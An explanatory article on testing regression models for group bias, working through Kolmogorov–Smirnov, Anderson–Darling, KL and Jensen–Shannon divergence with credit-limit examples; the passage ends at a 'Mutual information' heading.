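# Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests and KL divergence for detecting group bias in regression outputs

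## What does it mean to compare a model's numerical outputs between groups?

A regression model outputs a number, such as a credit limit, risk score, salary or forecast, while a classification model outputs a label, such as "approve" or "refuse". To check a regression model for group bias, an auditor compares its outputs, or its errors, between sensitive groups, which are groups of people who share a characteristic such as sex or race. Two common tools are the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which uses the largest gap between two groups' cumulative distributions, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is an average log ratio of one group's density to the other's. Both compare whole distributions, so the auditor must first choose which distribution to examine.

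For example, differences in credit limits between women and men became a public issue in November 2019, when a tech entrepreneur wrote on Twitter that Apple Card had offered him a limit 20 times his wife's, although the couple filed joint tax returns. The New York State Department of Financial Services analysed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants and found no unlawful discrimination, because women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes (*Report on Apple Card Investigation*, 2021). Comparing all women with all men, rather than only similar applicants, may give a different answer, because a model without sex among its inputs can still use income, which differs between women and men.

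### Distributions, CDFs and moments

Blascak and Tranfaglia (2021), in *Decomposing Gender Differences in Bankcard Credit Limits*, studied the total card limits of about 530,000 Americans who had taken out a mortgage without a co-applicant. Average credit scores were the same for both sexes (723), while reported income averaged $99,000 for men and $72,000 for women. In the paper's 2026 revision, the limits look like this:

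| Total card limit ($) | Women | Men | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 8,800 | 8,800 | 0 |
| Median | 20,700 | 21,000 | 300 |
| 75th percentile | 39,800 | 41,200 | 1,400 |
| Mean | 28,544 | 30,079 | 1,535 |

No single model produced these totals, which built up over many lenders' decisions, but they give a realistic idea of the shape. The gap is zero at the 25th percentile and grows towards the top. (These are pooled figures. The paper's separate estimates by decile put women $100 to $300 ahead at the median and below.)

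A distribution describes how often each value occurs in a group. The most useful form here is the cumulative distribution function (CDF), F(x) = P(X ≤ x), which gives the share of the group whose limit is at or below x. For the women in the table, F(20,700) = 0.5. The share above x is 1 − F(x). The inverse of the CDF takes a share and returns the corresponding value. *Related Distributions*, a handbook page from the US standards institute NIST, lists this inverse as the percent point function, but it is mostly called the quantile function in the fairness literature.

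Moments are a shorter description of the same thing. Writing E for the average over the group, the four in common use are:

- the mean, μ = E[x];
- the variance, σ² = E[(x − μ)²], which measures spread (its square root σ is the standard deviation);
- the skewness, E[((x − μ)/σ)³], which is zero for a symmetric distribution and positive when a long tail runs to the right;
- the kurtosis, E[((x − μ)/σ)⁴], which grows with the weight of extreme values in either direction. A normal distribution has kurtosis 3, and many programs subtract 3 so that the normal comes out at zero.

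Card limits have a long right tail. The men's mean is about $9,000 above their median because a minority with very large limits pulls the average up. Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022), in *Error Parity Fairness*, stop at the fourth moment because, they argue, higher moments become steadily harder to estimate and interpret.

### One rate, or every cut-off

For a yes-or-no decision, groups are easy to compare because one rate describes each group's whole distribution of outcomes. If a lender approves 60% of a group, it refuses the other 40%. In the loan example of *Fairness Metrics* (2020), the model puts 36 of 60 people from one group in the positive class and 12 of 40 from the other, so the rates are 0.6 and 0.3. Under the four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines, each group's selection rate must be at least 80% of the highest group's, and here the lower rate is 50% of the higher one.

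A numerical output has no such single rate. Suppose a model gives four women limits of $6,000, $8,000, $12,000 and $14,000, and four men limits of $2,000, $4,000, $16,000 and $18,000. Both groups average $10,000. The shares above a cut-off depend entirely on where the auditor puts it:

| Cut-off | Women above it | Men above it |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 100% | 50% |
| $10,000 | 50% | 50% |
| $15,000 | 0% | 50% |

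An auditor who checked only the $10,000 threshold, or only the mean, would find no difference. Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019) point out more generally in *Wasserstein Fair Classification* that parity at one threshold does not imply parity at others.

The remedy is to require equality at every cut-off. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019), in *Fair Regression*, write this condition as P(f(X) ≥ z | A = a) = P(f(X) ≥ z) for every group a and every cut-off z, where f(X) is the model's output. If it holds, any later yes-or-no rule that applies one common cut-off to the output gives every group the same rate of yes decisions. If it fails, the auditor needs to summarise the gaps at different cut-offs in one number. The largest gap is the KS distance. Jiang and colleagues instead average the gap over all cut-offs, and prove that this average is zero only when the distributions are identical.

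Some uses of a model don't require the groups' whole score distributions to match. If a bank approves everyone who scores above 700 and ignores the score otherwise, a gap between groups at 500 does no harm. For cases like this, *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026) requires equality only at chosen quantiles or cut-offs, such as an equal median or an equal approval rate at one threshold, and approaches the full condition as more are added. This approach suits credit limits less well, because the number itself affects the customer and no cut-off is an obvious choice.

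### Predictions or errors

Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, means that a model's outputs have the same distribution in every sensitive group. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) uses this definition and compares groups by their quantile functions, which give the output at each rank within a group.

Error parity, which Gursoy and Kakadiaris introduced, applies the same requirement to the prediction errors. The simplest error is prediction minus truth. For a credit limit, let the truth be the largest balance that a customer would have repaid in full, and suppose for now that we know it. The table covers eight customers and two models, with amounts in thousands of dollars.

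| Customer | Truth | Model A | Error of A | Model B | Error of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman 1 | 4 | 5 | +1 | 7 | +3 |
| Woman 2 | 6 | 5 | −1 | 7 | +1 |
| Woman 3 | 8 | 9 | +1 | 11 | +3 |
| Woman 4 | 10 | 9 | −1 | 11 | +1 |
| Man 1 | 8 | 9 | +1 | 7 | −1 |
| Man 2 | 10 | 9 | −1 | 7 | −3 |
| Man 3 | 12 | 13 | +1 | 11 | −1 |
| Man 4 | 14 | 13 | −1 | 11 | −3 |

Model A satisfies error parity because half the errors in each group are +1 and half are −1. It violates statistical parity because the women's limits average $7,000 and the men's $11,000. Model B satisfies statistical parity because it gives both groups the same set of limits, but every woman gets a higher limit than she could repay and every man a lower limit than he could repay.

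No model can satisfy both error parity and statistical parity for these customers. Error parity makes the average error equal in both groups, and statistical parity makes the average prediction equal. The average true value is the average prediction minus the average error, so it would have to be equal too, but it is 7 in one group and 11 in the other. Even a perfect model fails statistical parity here. *Fairness Metrics* makes the same point about classifiers, where statistical parity rules out the perfect predictor when the groups' true rates differ.

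Error parity relies on the true values being correct, so Gursoy and Kakadiaris require them to be available, reliable and unbiased. That requirement is hard to meet in lending, because a lender sees how a customer handled the limit it granted but never observes the limit that would have been right. Statistical parity doesn't require true values, but it treats every difference between the groups as suspect, including differences in what people can afford to repay. The same software can test either kind of parity, since an auditor can test statistical parity by entering predictions in place of errors.

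### Which error?

An auditor can define "error" in several ways, and the choice may change the audit's result. The signed difference shows whether a person was given too much credit or too little. It ignores proportion, so a $1,000 shortfall counts the same whether the person could carry $4,000 or $40,000. Averaging signed differences can also hide the size of the errors, since +1 and −1 cancel to zero, as they do under Model A.

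Absolute errors don't show whether a model predicted too high or too low. Under Model B, the women's absolute errors are 3, 1, 3, 1 and the men's are 1, 3, 1, 3. The two distributions are identical, so an auditor comparing them would pass a model that overpredicts for every woman and underpredicts for every man. Gursoy and Kakadiaris think this measure would rarely be relevant in practice, because overprediction and underprediction usually have different consequences. Squared errors also lose the direction unless the auditor restores the sign, and a few large errors can dominate the comparison.

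A percentage error is the difference between the prediction and the true value, divided by the true value. This helps when true values vary a lot in size, but it hides the amount of money involved, becomes large when the true value is small, and is undefined when the true value is zero. It can also change the conclusion. Model A's dollar errors are the same for women and men, but its percentage errors range from −17% to +25% for women and from −10% to +12.5% for men, because $1,000 is a larger share of the women's smaller true values. Where more than one measure is plausible, Gursoy and Kakadiaris advise repeating the analysis with each and reporting every result. That seems right, because an auditor who reports only one measure makes a judgement about fairness without disclosing it.

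### Averages or whole distributions

Many fairness criteria don't use the whole distribution. *Wasserstein Projection Distance for Fairness Testing of Regression Models* (Li, Park and Dao Duc, 2026) divides the common criteria into expectation-based ones, which compare averages, and distribution-based ones. Both kinds can require exact equality or allow a tolerance.

| Criterion | What the auditor checks | Based on | Equality |
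|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mean | Average prediction | Average | Exact |
| Accuracy parity | Average error, for example absolute error | Average | Exact |
| Bounded group loss | Average loss in each group, against a ceiling | Average | Tolerance |
| Statistical parity | All predictions | Distribution | Exact |
| Error parity | All errors | Distribution | Exact |
| KS fairness | All predictions, by KS distance | Distribution | Tolerance |

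If two groups have the same distribution of outputs, they also have the same mean, but the reverse does not hold. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) calls equal distributions "strong" demographic parity and equal means "weak" demographic parity. *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective* (2025) also treats the distributional criterion as stronger, because it covers the entire shape of the distribution. The four women and four men, whose group averages were both $10,000, satisfy weak parity but not strong parity.

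Bounded group loss requires each group's average loss to stay under a set limit and, unlike the other criteria, doesn't compare the groups with each other. One group's average loss can be five times another's if both are under the limit. Agarwal and colleagues consider this an advantage because developers don't have to make the model worse for one group to match the group that is hardest to predict.

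Li and colleagues build their test on expectation-based criteria because these are easier to interpret and more widely used, though they concede that such criteria may miss some distributional disparities. A gap of $1,535 between two means has a unit and a direction, so a lender can act on it. But a stronger criterion doesn't help if the auditor compares the wrong quantity. Model B passes equal mean, statistical parity and KS fairness, and it also passes accuracy parity if the auditor uses absolute errors. Its disparity between groups appears only when the auditor compares signed or percentage errors.

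### From a criterion to a test

These definitions all concern populations, but an auditor has only samples. Two samples from the same distribution will almost never match exactly, so the auditor needs a way to tell a real difference from chance variation. Statisticians start from a null hypothesis, a claim of no difference that they keep unless the data provide strong evidence against it. For statistical parity, the null hypothesis is that women's and men's outputs come from the same distribution. Li and colleagues phrase theirs as "the regressor is fair".

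JMP's teaching page *Hypothesis Testing* defines the p-value as the probability of results at least as extreme as the observed ones if the null hypothesis is true. A p-value of 0.03 means that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in 3% of such samples, not that the model has a 3% chance of being fair. The auditor rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is at or below a significance level chosen in advance, often 0.05.

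A test gives a false positive when it rejects although the distributions are the same, and a false negative when it fails to reject although they differ. The significance level caps the false positive rate. The chance of avoiding a false negative is the test's power, and Navarro and Foxcroft stress in their statistics textbook that nothing in the procedure guarantees any particular power. Suppose a regulator tests 200 lenders' models at the 0.05 level with power 0.6, and 100 of the models treat the groups alike while 100 do not. About 5 of the equal models will fail and about 40 of the unequal ones will pass, so about 40 of the 135 passing models will treat the groups differently.

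Gursoy and Kakadiaris conclude that a system is fair whenever their test fails to reject the null hypothesis. This is too generous, because the test can also fail to reject when the auditor has too few customers to detect that the model treats the groups differently.

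## How does the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compare two groups?

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test takes its name from the Soviet mathematicians Andrey Kolmogorov and Nikolai Smirnov, who developed it in the 1930s. It reduces the comparison of two groups to one number, the KS distance:

D = sup |F_A(x) − F_B(x)|

Here F_A and F_B are the two groups' CDFs, and "sup" (supremum) means the largest value over all x. D is 0 when the CDFs are identical and 1 when every output in one group lies below every output in the other.

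### Computing D by hand

Suppose a model gives five applicants from group A the scores 42, 48, 51, 55 and 60, and five from group B the scores 50, 54, 58, 63 and 70. The auditor sorts all ten scores and, for each one, calculates the share of each group that scored at or below it. This share is the group's empirical CDF, which changes only at observed scores, so the auditor doesn't need to check the values in between.

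| Score | Group | Share of A at or below | Share of B at or below | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 48 | A | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 50 | B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 51 | A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 54 | B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 55 | A | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 58 | B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 60 | A | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 63 | B | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 70 | B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The largest gap, D, is 0.4. Group B looks better off because its scores are higher at every rank. But with only five people in each group, chance could easily produce a gap like this. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if both groups' scores came from the same distribution.

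### Why the shape of the outputs doesn't matter

D depends only on the order of the letters in the "Group" column: A A B A B A B A B B. If the top score were 700 instead of 70, the order would be the same and D would still be 0.4.

Suppose the null hypothesis is true, so both groups' scores come from the same distribution. If no two scores are tied, all 252 orderings of five As and five Bs are equally likely. Reading from the lowest score upwards, F_A − F_B rises by 0.2 at each A and falls by 0.2 at each B. The gap stays below 0.4 only if the difference returns to zero after every second letter. The ordering must then consist of five pairs, each AB or BA, which gives 2⁵ = 32 possibilities. The other 220 orderings have a gap of at least 0.4, so the exact p-value is 220/252 = 0.87.

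The same kind of counting gives the whole null distribution for two groups of five:

| D at least | Orderings out of 252 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 252 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 220 | 0.87 |
| 0.6 | 90 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 0.08 |
| 1.0 | 2 | 0.008 |

Nothing in this table depends on what the scores measure or how they are spread. It applies equally to credit limits with a long right tail and to risk scores bunched around an average, so the auditor doesn't have to assume that outputs are normal. Taking the logarithm of every credit limit wouldn't change the result either. (Tied outputs break the counting argument, which matters for models that round.)

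With hundreds of people in each group, a formula can replace the count. Let n and m be the group sizes and λ = D·√(nm/(n+m)). For large samples the p-value is approximately

p ≈ 2(e^(−2λ²) − e^(−8λ²) + e^(−18λ²) − …)

At the usual significance levels only the first term matters. Setting 2e^(−2λ²) equal to 0.05 gives λ = 1.358, so the auditor rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level when

D > 1.358·√((n+m)/(nm))

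The constant is 1.224 for the 10% level and 1.628 for the 1% level. With 500 women and 500 men, the 5% critical value is 0.086. For the ten applicants above, the formula gives p = 0.82 and the exact count gives 0.87, so an exact calculation is better for small samples.

### The largest gap in pass rates

Suppose a lender approves everyone whose score is above a cut-off z. The approval rate is 1 − F_A(z) in group A and 1 − F_B(z) in group B, so the two rates differ by |F_A(z) − F_B(z)|, the gap between the CDFs at z. D is therefore the largest difference in approval rates that any single cut-off could produce. This is probably the most useful way for an auditor to read D, because it covers cut-offs that nobody has chosen yet. If D is 0.05, no common cut-off applied to these outputs can produce a difference of more than five percentage points among these people.

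A small D doesn't guarantee that the rates are close in proportion, though. In the example, four cut-offs produce the maximum gap:

| Approve scores above | A approved | B approved | Gap | A's rate as a share of B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 60% | 100% | 40 points | 60% |
| 51 | 40% | 80% | 40 points | 50% |
| 55 | 20% | 60% | 40 points | 33% |
| 60 | 0% | 40% | 40 points | 0% |

By the four-fifths rule, the disparity gets steadily worse down the table, while D stays the same. This difference between the measures matters most when few people are selected. D can be only 0.03 even when 4% of one group and 1% of the other pass a cut-off, a ratio of one quarter.

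D also does not measure how far apart the outputs are in points or dollars. Comparing the two groups' scores rank by rank gives differences of 8, 6, 7, 8 and 10 points, an average of 7.8. Changing the top score to 700 raises that average to 133.8 but leaves D at 0.4. This omission is harmless for a score that a lender only compares with a cut-off, but serious for a credit limit.

### D as a tolerance in training

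Developers also use the KS distance while they build a model, because exact statistical parity can make the model less accurate. Zhao (2021), in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression*, proved that if a model satisfies statistical parity, the two groups' average absolute errors must add up to at least the difference between the groups' average true values. Model B in the previous section's table of eight customers meets this bound exactly. The groups' average true values are $7,000 and $11,000, a difference of $4,000, and the model's average absolute error is $2,000 in each group.

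Agarwal and colleagues therefore let developers choose how much disparity to accept. Their method minimises prediction error subject to the condition that, for every group a and every cut-off z,

|P(f(X) ≥ z | A = a) − P(f(X) ≥ z)| ≤ ε_a

where ε_a is the tolerance for group a. A tolerance of zero gives exact statistical parity, and a developer can set a stricter tolerance for some groups than for others.

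This condition compares each group with the whole population, while D compares the groups with each other. With two groups, group A's largest gap from the overall distribution is p_B·D, where p_B is group B's share of the population. If the groups are the same size, each group's gap is half of D, so a tolerance of 0.05 allows their pass rates to differ by up to ten percentage points. If one group is 10% of the population, the same tolerance allows only about 5.6 points. Zhao's definition of approximate parity limits the distance between the two groups directly, so an ε of 0.05 allows a difference of up to five points whatever the group sizes. Tolerances from papers that use different definitions are therefore not directly comparable.

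Because the condition covers infinitely many cut-offs, Agarwal and colleagues scale all predictions to lie between 0 and 1 and round them down to a grid of N evenly spaced values, which leaves only N cut-offs to check. The rounding adds at most 1/N to the model's expected loss. Each cut-off then becomes a yes-or-no classification problem ("is this person's output at least z?"), which standard software can solve. The algorithm repeatedly retrains the model, putting more weight on the group and cut-off combinations where the gap exceeds the tolerance, and returns a random mixture of the models it trained. On new data, the gap may exceed the tolerance by an amount that shrinks as the group's sample grows.

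Agarwal and colleagues tested the method with a 40-point grid on data about incomes, law students' grades and crime rates in US communities. It cut the disparity substantially with little loss of accuracy, except on the crime data, where reducing disparity lowered accuracy more. On the income data, an older method that enforced parity at only one cut-off did slightly better. They attributed this to shortcuts they had taken to make training faster.

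The KS distance has remained a common measure since then. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2020) defines demographic parity as a KS distance of zero between groups. Suárez Ferreira, Slavkovik and Casillas (2025), in *General procedure to measure fairness in regression problems*, list the KS test among seven approaches to measuring statistical parity in regression. They consider KS-based definitions better justified statistically than comparing average outcomes, although they use averages in their own experiments. For characteristics like age, which don't divide people into natural groups, they recommend other measures, such as correlation.

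Fair-regression papers still reported D in 2026. In *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) measure disparity with D in every experiment. They also tune one version of their method by choosing the most accurate of the settings whose D is among the lowest 10%. In *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression*, Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri (2026) call D the "global unfairness" of a model and, for more than two groups, take the largest value over all pairs. They also define a version that ignores every cut-off below a chosen threshold, for uses such as selecting high-risk hospital patients for intensive monitoring.

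Some of this work now uses other distances. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* sets its tolerance with Wasserstein distances, which compare the groups' outputs at the same rank. The simplest is the average gap across ranks, which is 7.8 points in the example above. Such a tolerance is measured in points or dollars, which suits credit limits and salaries better than a limit on pass rates does.

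### A distance and a significance test

People use "KS" both for the distance D and for the significance test based on it. D measures the gap between the two groups' distributions, while the test measures how unlikely a gap that large would be if the distributions were the same. Gursoy and Kakadiaris point out that Agarwal and colleagues, like the 2020 Wasserstein paper, compute the distance without testing a hypothesis. That is reasonable for training a model, but an auditor who reports only D can mislead readers.

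A low p-value doesn't show that a gap matters, because a large sample can make even a trivial gap statistically significant. Small samples can also make a fair model look unfair, because D can't be negative and chance differences always push it above zero. In the table of 252 orderings, D averages 0.46 when two groups of five come from the same distribution, which is more than the 0.4 in the example.

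Sampling variation alone can still produce a noticeable KS distance, D, at the sample sizes that researchers use. Le Nhat and colleagues hold out 20% of their 1,994 US communities for testing, which leaves roughly 200 in each group. By the large-sample formula, a model with identical output distributions in both groups would show an average D of about 0.09 with groups of that size. A reported D of 0.09 on such data is therefore no evidence of unfairness, which is a good reason to publish D with the group sizes and the p-value.

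The two meanings are easy to confuse. FairPlay's *The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test*, an explainer from a company that sells fairness software to lenders, wrongly describes a high statistic as a sign that the distributions are "significantly different", but correctly tells readers to check the p-value to see whether the result is significant.

### Gaps in the tails

The KS test is weak at detecting differences among the highest and lowest outputs. Chance variation is larger in the middle of a distribution than at its ends. If a share H of all people fall below a cut-off, the variance of the gap between two samples at that cut-off is proportional to H(1 − H), which is 0.25 at the median and only 0.0196 at the 98th percentile. The KS test applies one critical value to every cut-off, set high enough to allow for chance gaps in the middle. A gap in the tail can therefore fall well below the critical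 value even when it is very unlikely to have arisen by chance.

Suppose a model sets credit limits for 1,000 women and 1,000 men. It gives 40 men and no women a limit above $50,000, and the other 960 men's limits have the same distribution as the women's. The largest gap between the CDFs is 0.04, at $50,000. The 5% critical value is 0.061 and the p-value is about 0.40, so the KS test does not detect the difference. Yet if limits were unrelated to sex, the chance that the 40 highest would all belong to one sex is roughly one in a trillion.

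The Anderson–Darling test, which Theodore Anderson and Donald Darling introduced in 1952, corrects for this by dividing the squared gap at each point by H(1 − H). For two groups the statistic is

A² = (nm/(n+m)) ∫ (F_A − F_B)² / (H(1 − H)) dH

where H is now the CDF of both groups combined. The integral averages the weighted gap over everyone in the two samples, so the result also reflects gaps that persist over a wide range of outputs, while D records only the single largest one. A squared gap gets a weight of 4 at the median and 51 at the 98th percentile. A four-point gap at the 98th percentile therefore counts as much as a 14-point gap at the median.

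For the 2,000 credit limits, A² is about 2.8, which exceeds the large-sample critical value of 2.49 at the 5% level, so the Anderson–Darling test detects the difference that the KS test misses. With the same percentages but only 500 people in each group, A² would be about 1.4, and the Anderson–Darling test would miss the difference too. An auditor who already suspects a problem above $50,000 should compare the rates at that cut-off instead.

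Gursoy and Kakadiaris chose the Anderson–Darling test for their error parity audits partly because of this sensitivity to the tails and partly because it handles several groups at once. With five racial groups, an auditor would need ten KS tests to compare every pair. Statisticians have extended the KS test to several samples, but Gursoy and Kakadiaris found that software for the extended version is not widely available. SciPy, a standard Python library, includes the k-sample Anderson–Darling test, where k is the number of groups. The test compares each group's CDF with the CDF of all groups combined and adds up the weighted squared gaps.

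Their other reason was power, for which they rely on *Comparing distributions*. In that paper, Engmann and Cousineau compared the two tests with response times in mind and found Anderson–Darling more powerful, including when the distributions differed only in location or only in spread. *Comparison of two distributions*, a set of online statistics notes, also rates the KS test as less powerful than its rivals, though it calls the test the simplest and most versatile option.

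The Anderson–Darling test seems the right choice for testing, particularly for outputs such as card limits, where Blascak and Tranfaglia found that the gap between women and men grows at higher limits. But A² has no plain meaning for a lender or a regulator, while D translates directly into pass rates. An auditor can use A² to test for a difference and report D to show its size.

The Cramér–von Mises test, a related test that appears less often in fairness work, averages the squared gap between the two groups' cumulative distributions without giving extra weight to the tails. For the 2,000 credit limits, its statistic is about 0.27, below the 5% critical value of 0.46, so like the KS test it does not detect the difference.

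Kuiper's test adds the largest gap in one direction to the largest gap in the other, which makes it better at finding differences in spread. In the previous section's example, four women had limits between $6,000 and $14,000, while two men had limits below that range and two above it. D is only 0.5, because no single cut-off separates the groups better. Kuiper's statistic is 1, its maximum, because the band from $5,000 to $15,000 contains every woman's limit and no man's.

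### The other "KS" in credit scoring

Lenders have for years used the KS statistic differently, to measure how well a model's scores separate borrowers who repaid from those who didn't, and this is usually what "KS" means in their documents. Experian, a credit bureau, defines it as the maximum difference between the cumulative score distributions of "bad" accounts (not repaid) and "good" accounts (repaid). If 70% of bad accounts and 25% of good accounts score below some cut-off, and the gap is no larger at any other cut-off, the model has a KS of 45%.

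Credit scoring uses the same KS calculation as a bias audit but interprets the result in the opposite way. A high KS between good and bad borrowers means that the model predicts repayment well, so Experian treats a higher value as a sign of a stronger model. In a bias audit, a high KS between women and men means that the model's outputs differ by sex. A model that gave everyone the same score would have a KS of zero for both comparisons, so its scores would be equal across the sexes but useless for lending. When a lender's validation report gives a KS of 45, an auditor should check which two groups it compares before drawing conclusions about bias.

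## What does KL divergence measure, and how is it estimated from outputs?

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares how common each output is in two groups. Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, two American mathematicians, introduced it in 1951. If outputs fall into bands, and P and Q are the shares of each group in each band, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

where the sum runs over the bands. Here is the calculation for some invented credit limits:

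| Credit limit | Women (P) | Men (Q) | P/Q | ln(P/Q) | P × ln(P/Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $10,000 | 40% | 20% | 2.00 | 0.693 | 0.277 |
| $10,000–20,000 | 30% | 30% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| $20,000–40,000 | 20% | 30% | 0.67 | −0.405 | −0.081 |
| Over $40,000 | 10% | 20% | 0.50 | −0.693 | −0.069 |

The last column adds up to 0.127, which is KL(women‖men). Each log ratio measures how strongly a limit in that band suggests the customer is a woman, and KL is the average of these log ratios over the women. Since e^0.127 ≈ 1.14, a typical woman's limit is about 1.14 times as common among women as among men. KL is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms.

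For outputs that don't fall into bands, densities replace the shares. A group's density p(x) is its share per dollar (or per point) around the value x, and the sum becomes an integral:

KL(P‖Q) = ∫ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)) dx

Taking the logarithm of every credit limit changes neither this integral nor the KS distance D, so KL divergence, like D, does not measure how far apart the groups' limits are in dollars.

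### The formula for normal distributions

If both groups' outputs are normally distributed, with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the integral reduces to

KL = (μ₁ − μ₂)²/(2σ₂²) + ½(σ₁²/σ₂² − 1 − ln(σ₁²/σ₂²))

The first term is zero when the means are equal, and the second is zero when the variances are equal. Suppose women's risk scores average 600 and men's 650, with a standard deviation of 100 in both groups. The second term is then zero, so KL is 50²/(2 × 100²) = 0.125. Because the formula squares the difference in means, KL would also be 0.125 if women averaged 650 and men 600.

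Outputs with a long tail, such as card limits, are not normal. For these outputs, the formula gives the KL between two normal distributions with the groups' means and variances, so it ignores any difference in skewness. An auditor can take logarithms of the limits first, which often brings them closer to normal and doesn't change the true KL.

### Why the two directions differ

KL(P‖Q) and KL(Q‖P) usually differ. Suppose two normally distributed groups share a mean and have standard deviations of 2 and 1. With the wider group first, KL is ln(1/2) + 4/2 − 1/2 = 0.81. With the narrower group first, it is ln 2 + 1/8 − 1/2 = 0.32.

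The difference arises because KL averages over the first group. The wider group has many members far from the mean, where the narrower group has almost none. At three units from the mean, the wider group's density is about 15 times the narrower group's. The narrower group clusters near the mean, where its density is at most twice the wider group's. So the evidence per person is stronger, on average, in the wider group.

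The KL values and the asymmetry between them don't show which group the model harms. If a lender approves everyone above a cut-off one unit higher than the shared mean, it approves 31% of the wider group and 16% of the narrower one. If it moves the cut-off to one unit below the mean, it approves 69% of the wider group and 84% of the narrower one. The KL values are 0.81 and 0.32 in both cases. In the risk score example, KL is 0.125 in both directions, even though one group averages 50 points less.

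*On the Properties of Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) shows how large KL between two normal distributions can be in one direction, given its value in the other. If KL is 0.32 one way, it can be at most 0.81 the other way, so the example above is as lopsided as possible. Small values are nearly symmetric. If KL is 0.01 one way, it is at most 0.0115 the other way.

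KL also does not satisfy the triangle inequality, which matters when an audit covers more than two groups. Suppose three racial groups have normally distributed scores with equal spread and evenly spaced means. If KL is 0.01 between neighbouring groups, it is 0.04 between the outer two, above the 0.02 that the triangle inequality would allow. An auditor who compares each minority group only with the majority could therefore miss a larger difference between two minority groups.

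### Estimating KL from a sample

The auditor has a list of outputs, not a density. D needs only the order of the outputs, but for KL the auditor must first estimate how common each output is in each group. For the ten applicants in the previous section (42, 48, 51, 55 and 60 in group A; 50, 54, 58, 63 and 70 in group B), the result depends almost entirely on the method:

| Method | Setting | Estimate of KL(A‖B) |
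|---|---|---|
| Histogram | Below 55; 55 and above | 0.08 |
| Histogram | 40s; 50s; 60 and above | Infinite |
| Kernel density | Bandwidth of 5 points | 0.44 |
| Kernel density | Bandwidth of 2 points | 1.80 |
| Nearest neighbour | One neighbour | −0.48 |
| Normal formula | Sample means and variances | 0.64 |

A histogram is the simplest method. The auditor divides the scores into bins, calculates each group's share in each bin and applies the formula for bands. Wide bins hide differences within a bin, while narrow bins contain too few people to estimate the shares reliably.

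The kernel method places a small bell curve over each person's score, instead of sorting scores into fixed bins, and averages the curves within each group to get a smooth density. The auditor then calculates the log ratio of the two densities at each of A's scores and averages the results. The width of each curve, called the bandwidth, matters most where one group has few scores. With a bandwidth of 2, the applicant who scored 42 accounts for almost nine-tenths of the estimate, because the nearest score in B is eight points away and B's estimated density at 42 is close to zero.

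The nearest-neighbour method uses distances between people instead of densities. For each person in A, the auditor finds the distance ρ to the nearest other member of A and the distance ν to the nearest member of B. If ν is larger, B is probably sparser around that score. With n people in A and m in B, the estimate is

average of ln(ν/ρ) + ln(m/(n − 1))

The last term corrects for the number of possible neighbours, which is five in B and four in A. For the applicant who scored 42, ρ is 6 and ν is 8. The other four applicants in A are all closer to someone in B than to anyone else in A, which makes the estimate negative even though KL divergence is never negative.

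Ten people are far too few for any of these methods, and larger samples bring the estimates closer together. Zhao and Lai (2020), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of KL Divergence for Continuous Distributions*, proved that the error of the nearest-neighbour method eventually shrinks at the best rate any method can achieve. A refined version in *Information-theoretic evaluation of covariate distributions models* (2024) counts each group's neighbours within the same radius of a person, which reduces the estimate's bias in small samples.

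Neither version can handle repeated values, because two people with the same output have a distance of zero, which makes the logarithm undefined. The 2024 paper avoids this by deleting duplicates from its simulated samples, but that would be a mistake in a credit audit. If a model gives 300 women a limit of exactly $5,000, deleting duplicates would leave one of them and erase the pattern the auditor is looking for. A histogram is safer for rounded outputs.

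### Empty bins and Jensen–Shannon divergence

The estimate in the table is infinite because of the 40s bin. Two of A's five applicants scored in that range and none of B's did, so the bin contributes 0.4 × ln(0.4/0).

Large samples can have the same problem. In the previous section's example of 2,000 credit limits, 40 of the 1,000 men and none of the women had limits above $50,000, while the distributions below that point were the same. KL(men‖women) is infinite, while KL(women‖men) is 0.04. If one woman had a limit above $50,000, KL(men‖women) would drop to about 0.11.

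A common fix for empty bins is to add a small number to every count, but the estimate depends on the number chosen. With two bins, above and below $50,000, adding 1 to each count gives an estimate of 0.11, and adding 0.01 gives 0.29.

This problem has no general solution. *Estimation of KL Divergence* (2016) proves that no estimator is consistent for every pair of discrete distributions, even with only two categories. (A consistent estimator approaches the true value as the sample grows.) The second distribution may include probabilities that are too small to detect in a given sample but still contribute heavily to KL. *Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions* (2016) reaches the same result and shows that estimation becomes possible if the ratio P/Q has a known upper bound. The sample from the second group must then grow in proportion to that bound. This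 is a statistical reason, unrelated to fairness, to put the larger group second.

The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence avoids infinite values by comparing each group with the average of the two distributions, M = ½(P + Q):

JS = ½KL(P‖M) + ½KL(Q‖M)

M is at least half of P and half of Q everywhere, so neither P/M nor Q/M can exceed 2, and JS can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69. Swapping P and Q doesn't change JS. For the 2,000 credit limits, JS is finite, at 0.014. Chance alone would almost never produce the pattern in these limits, but 0.014 looks negligible beside the maximum of 0.69.

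### Mutual information

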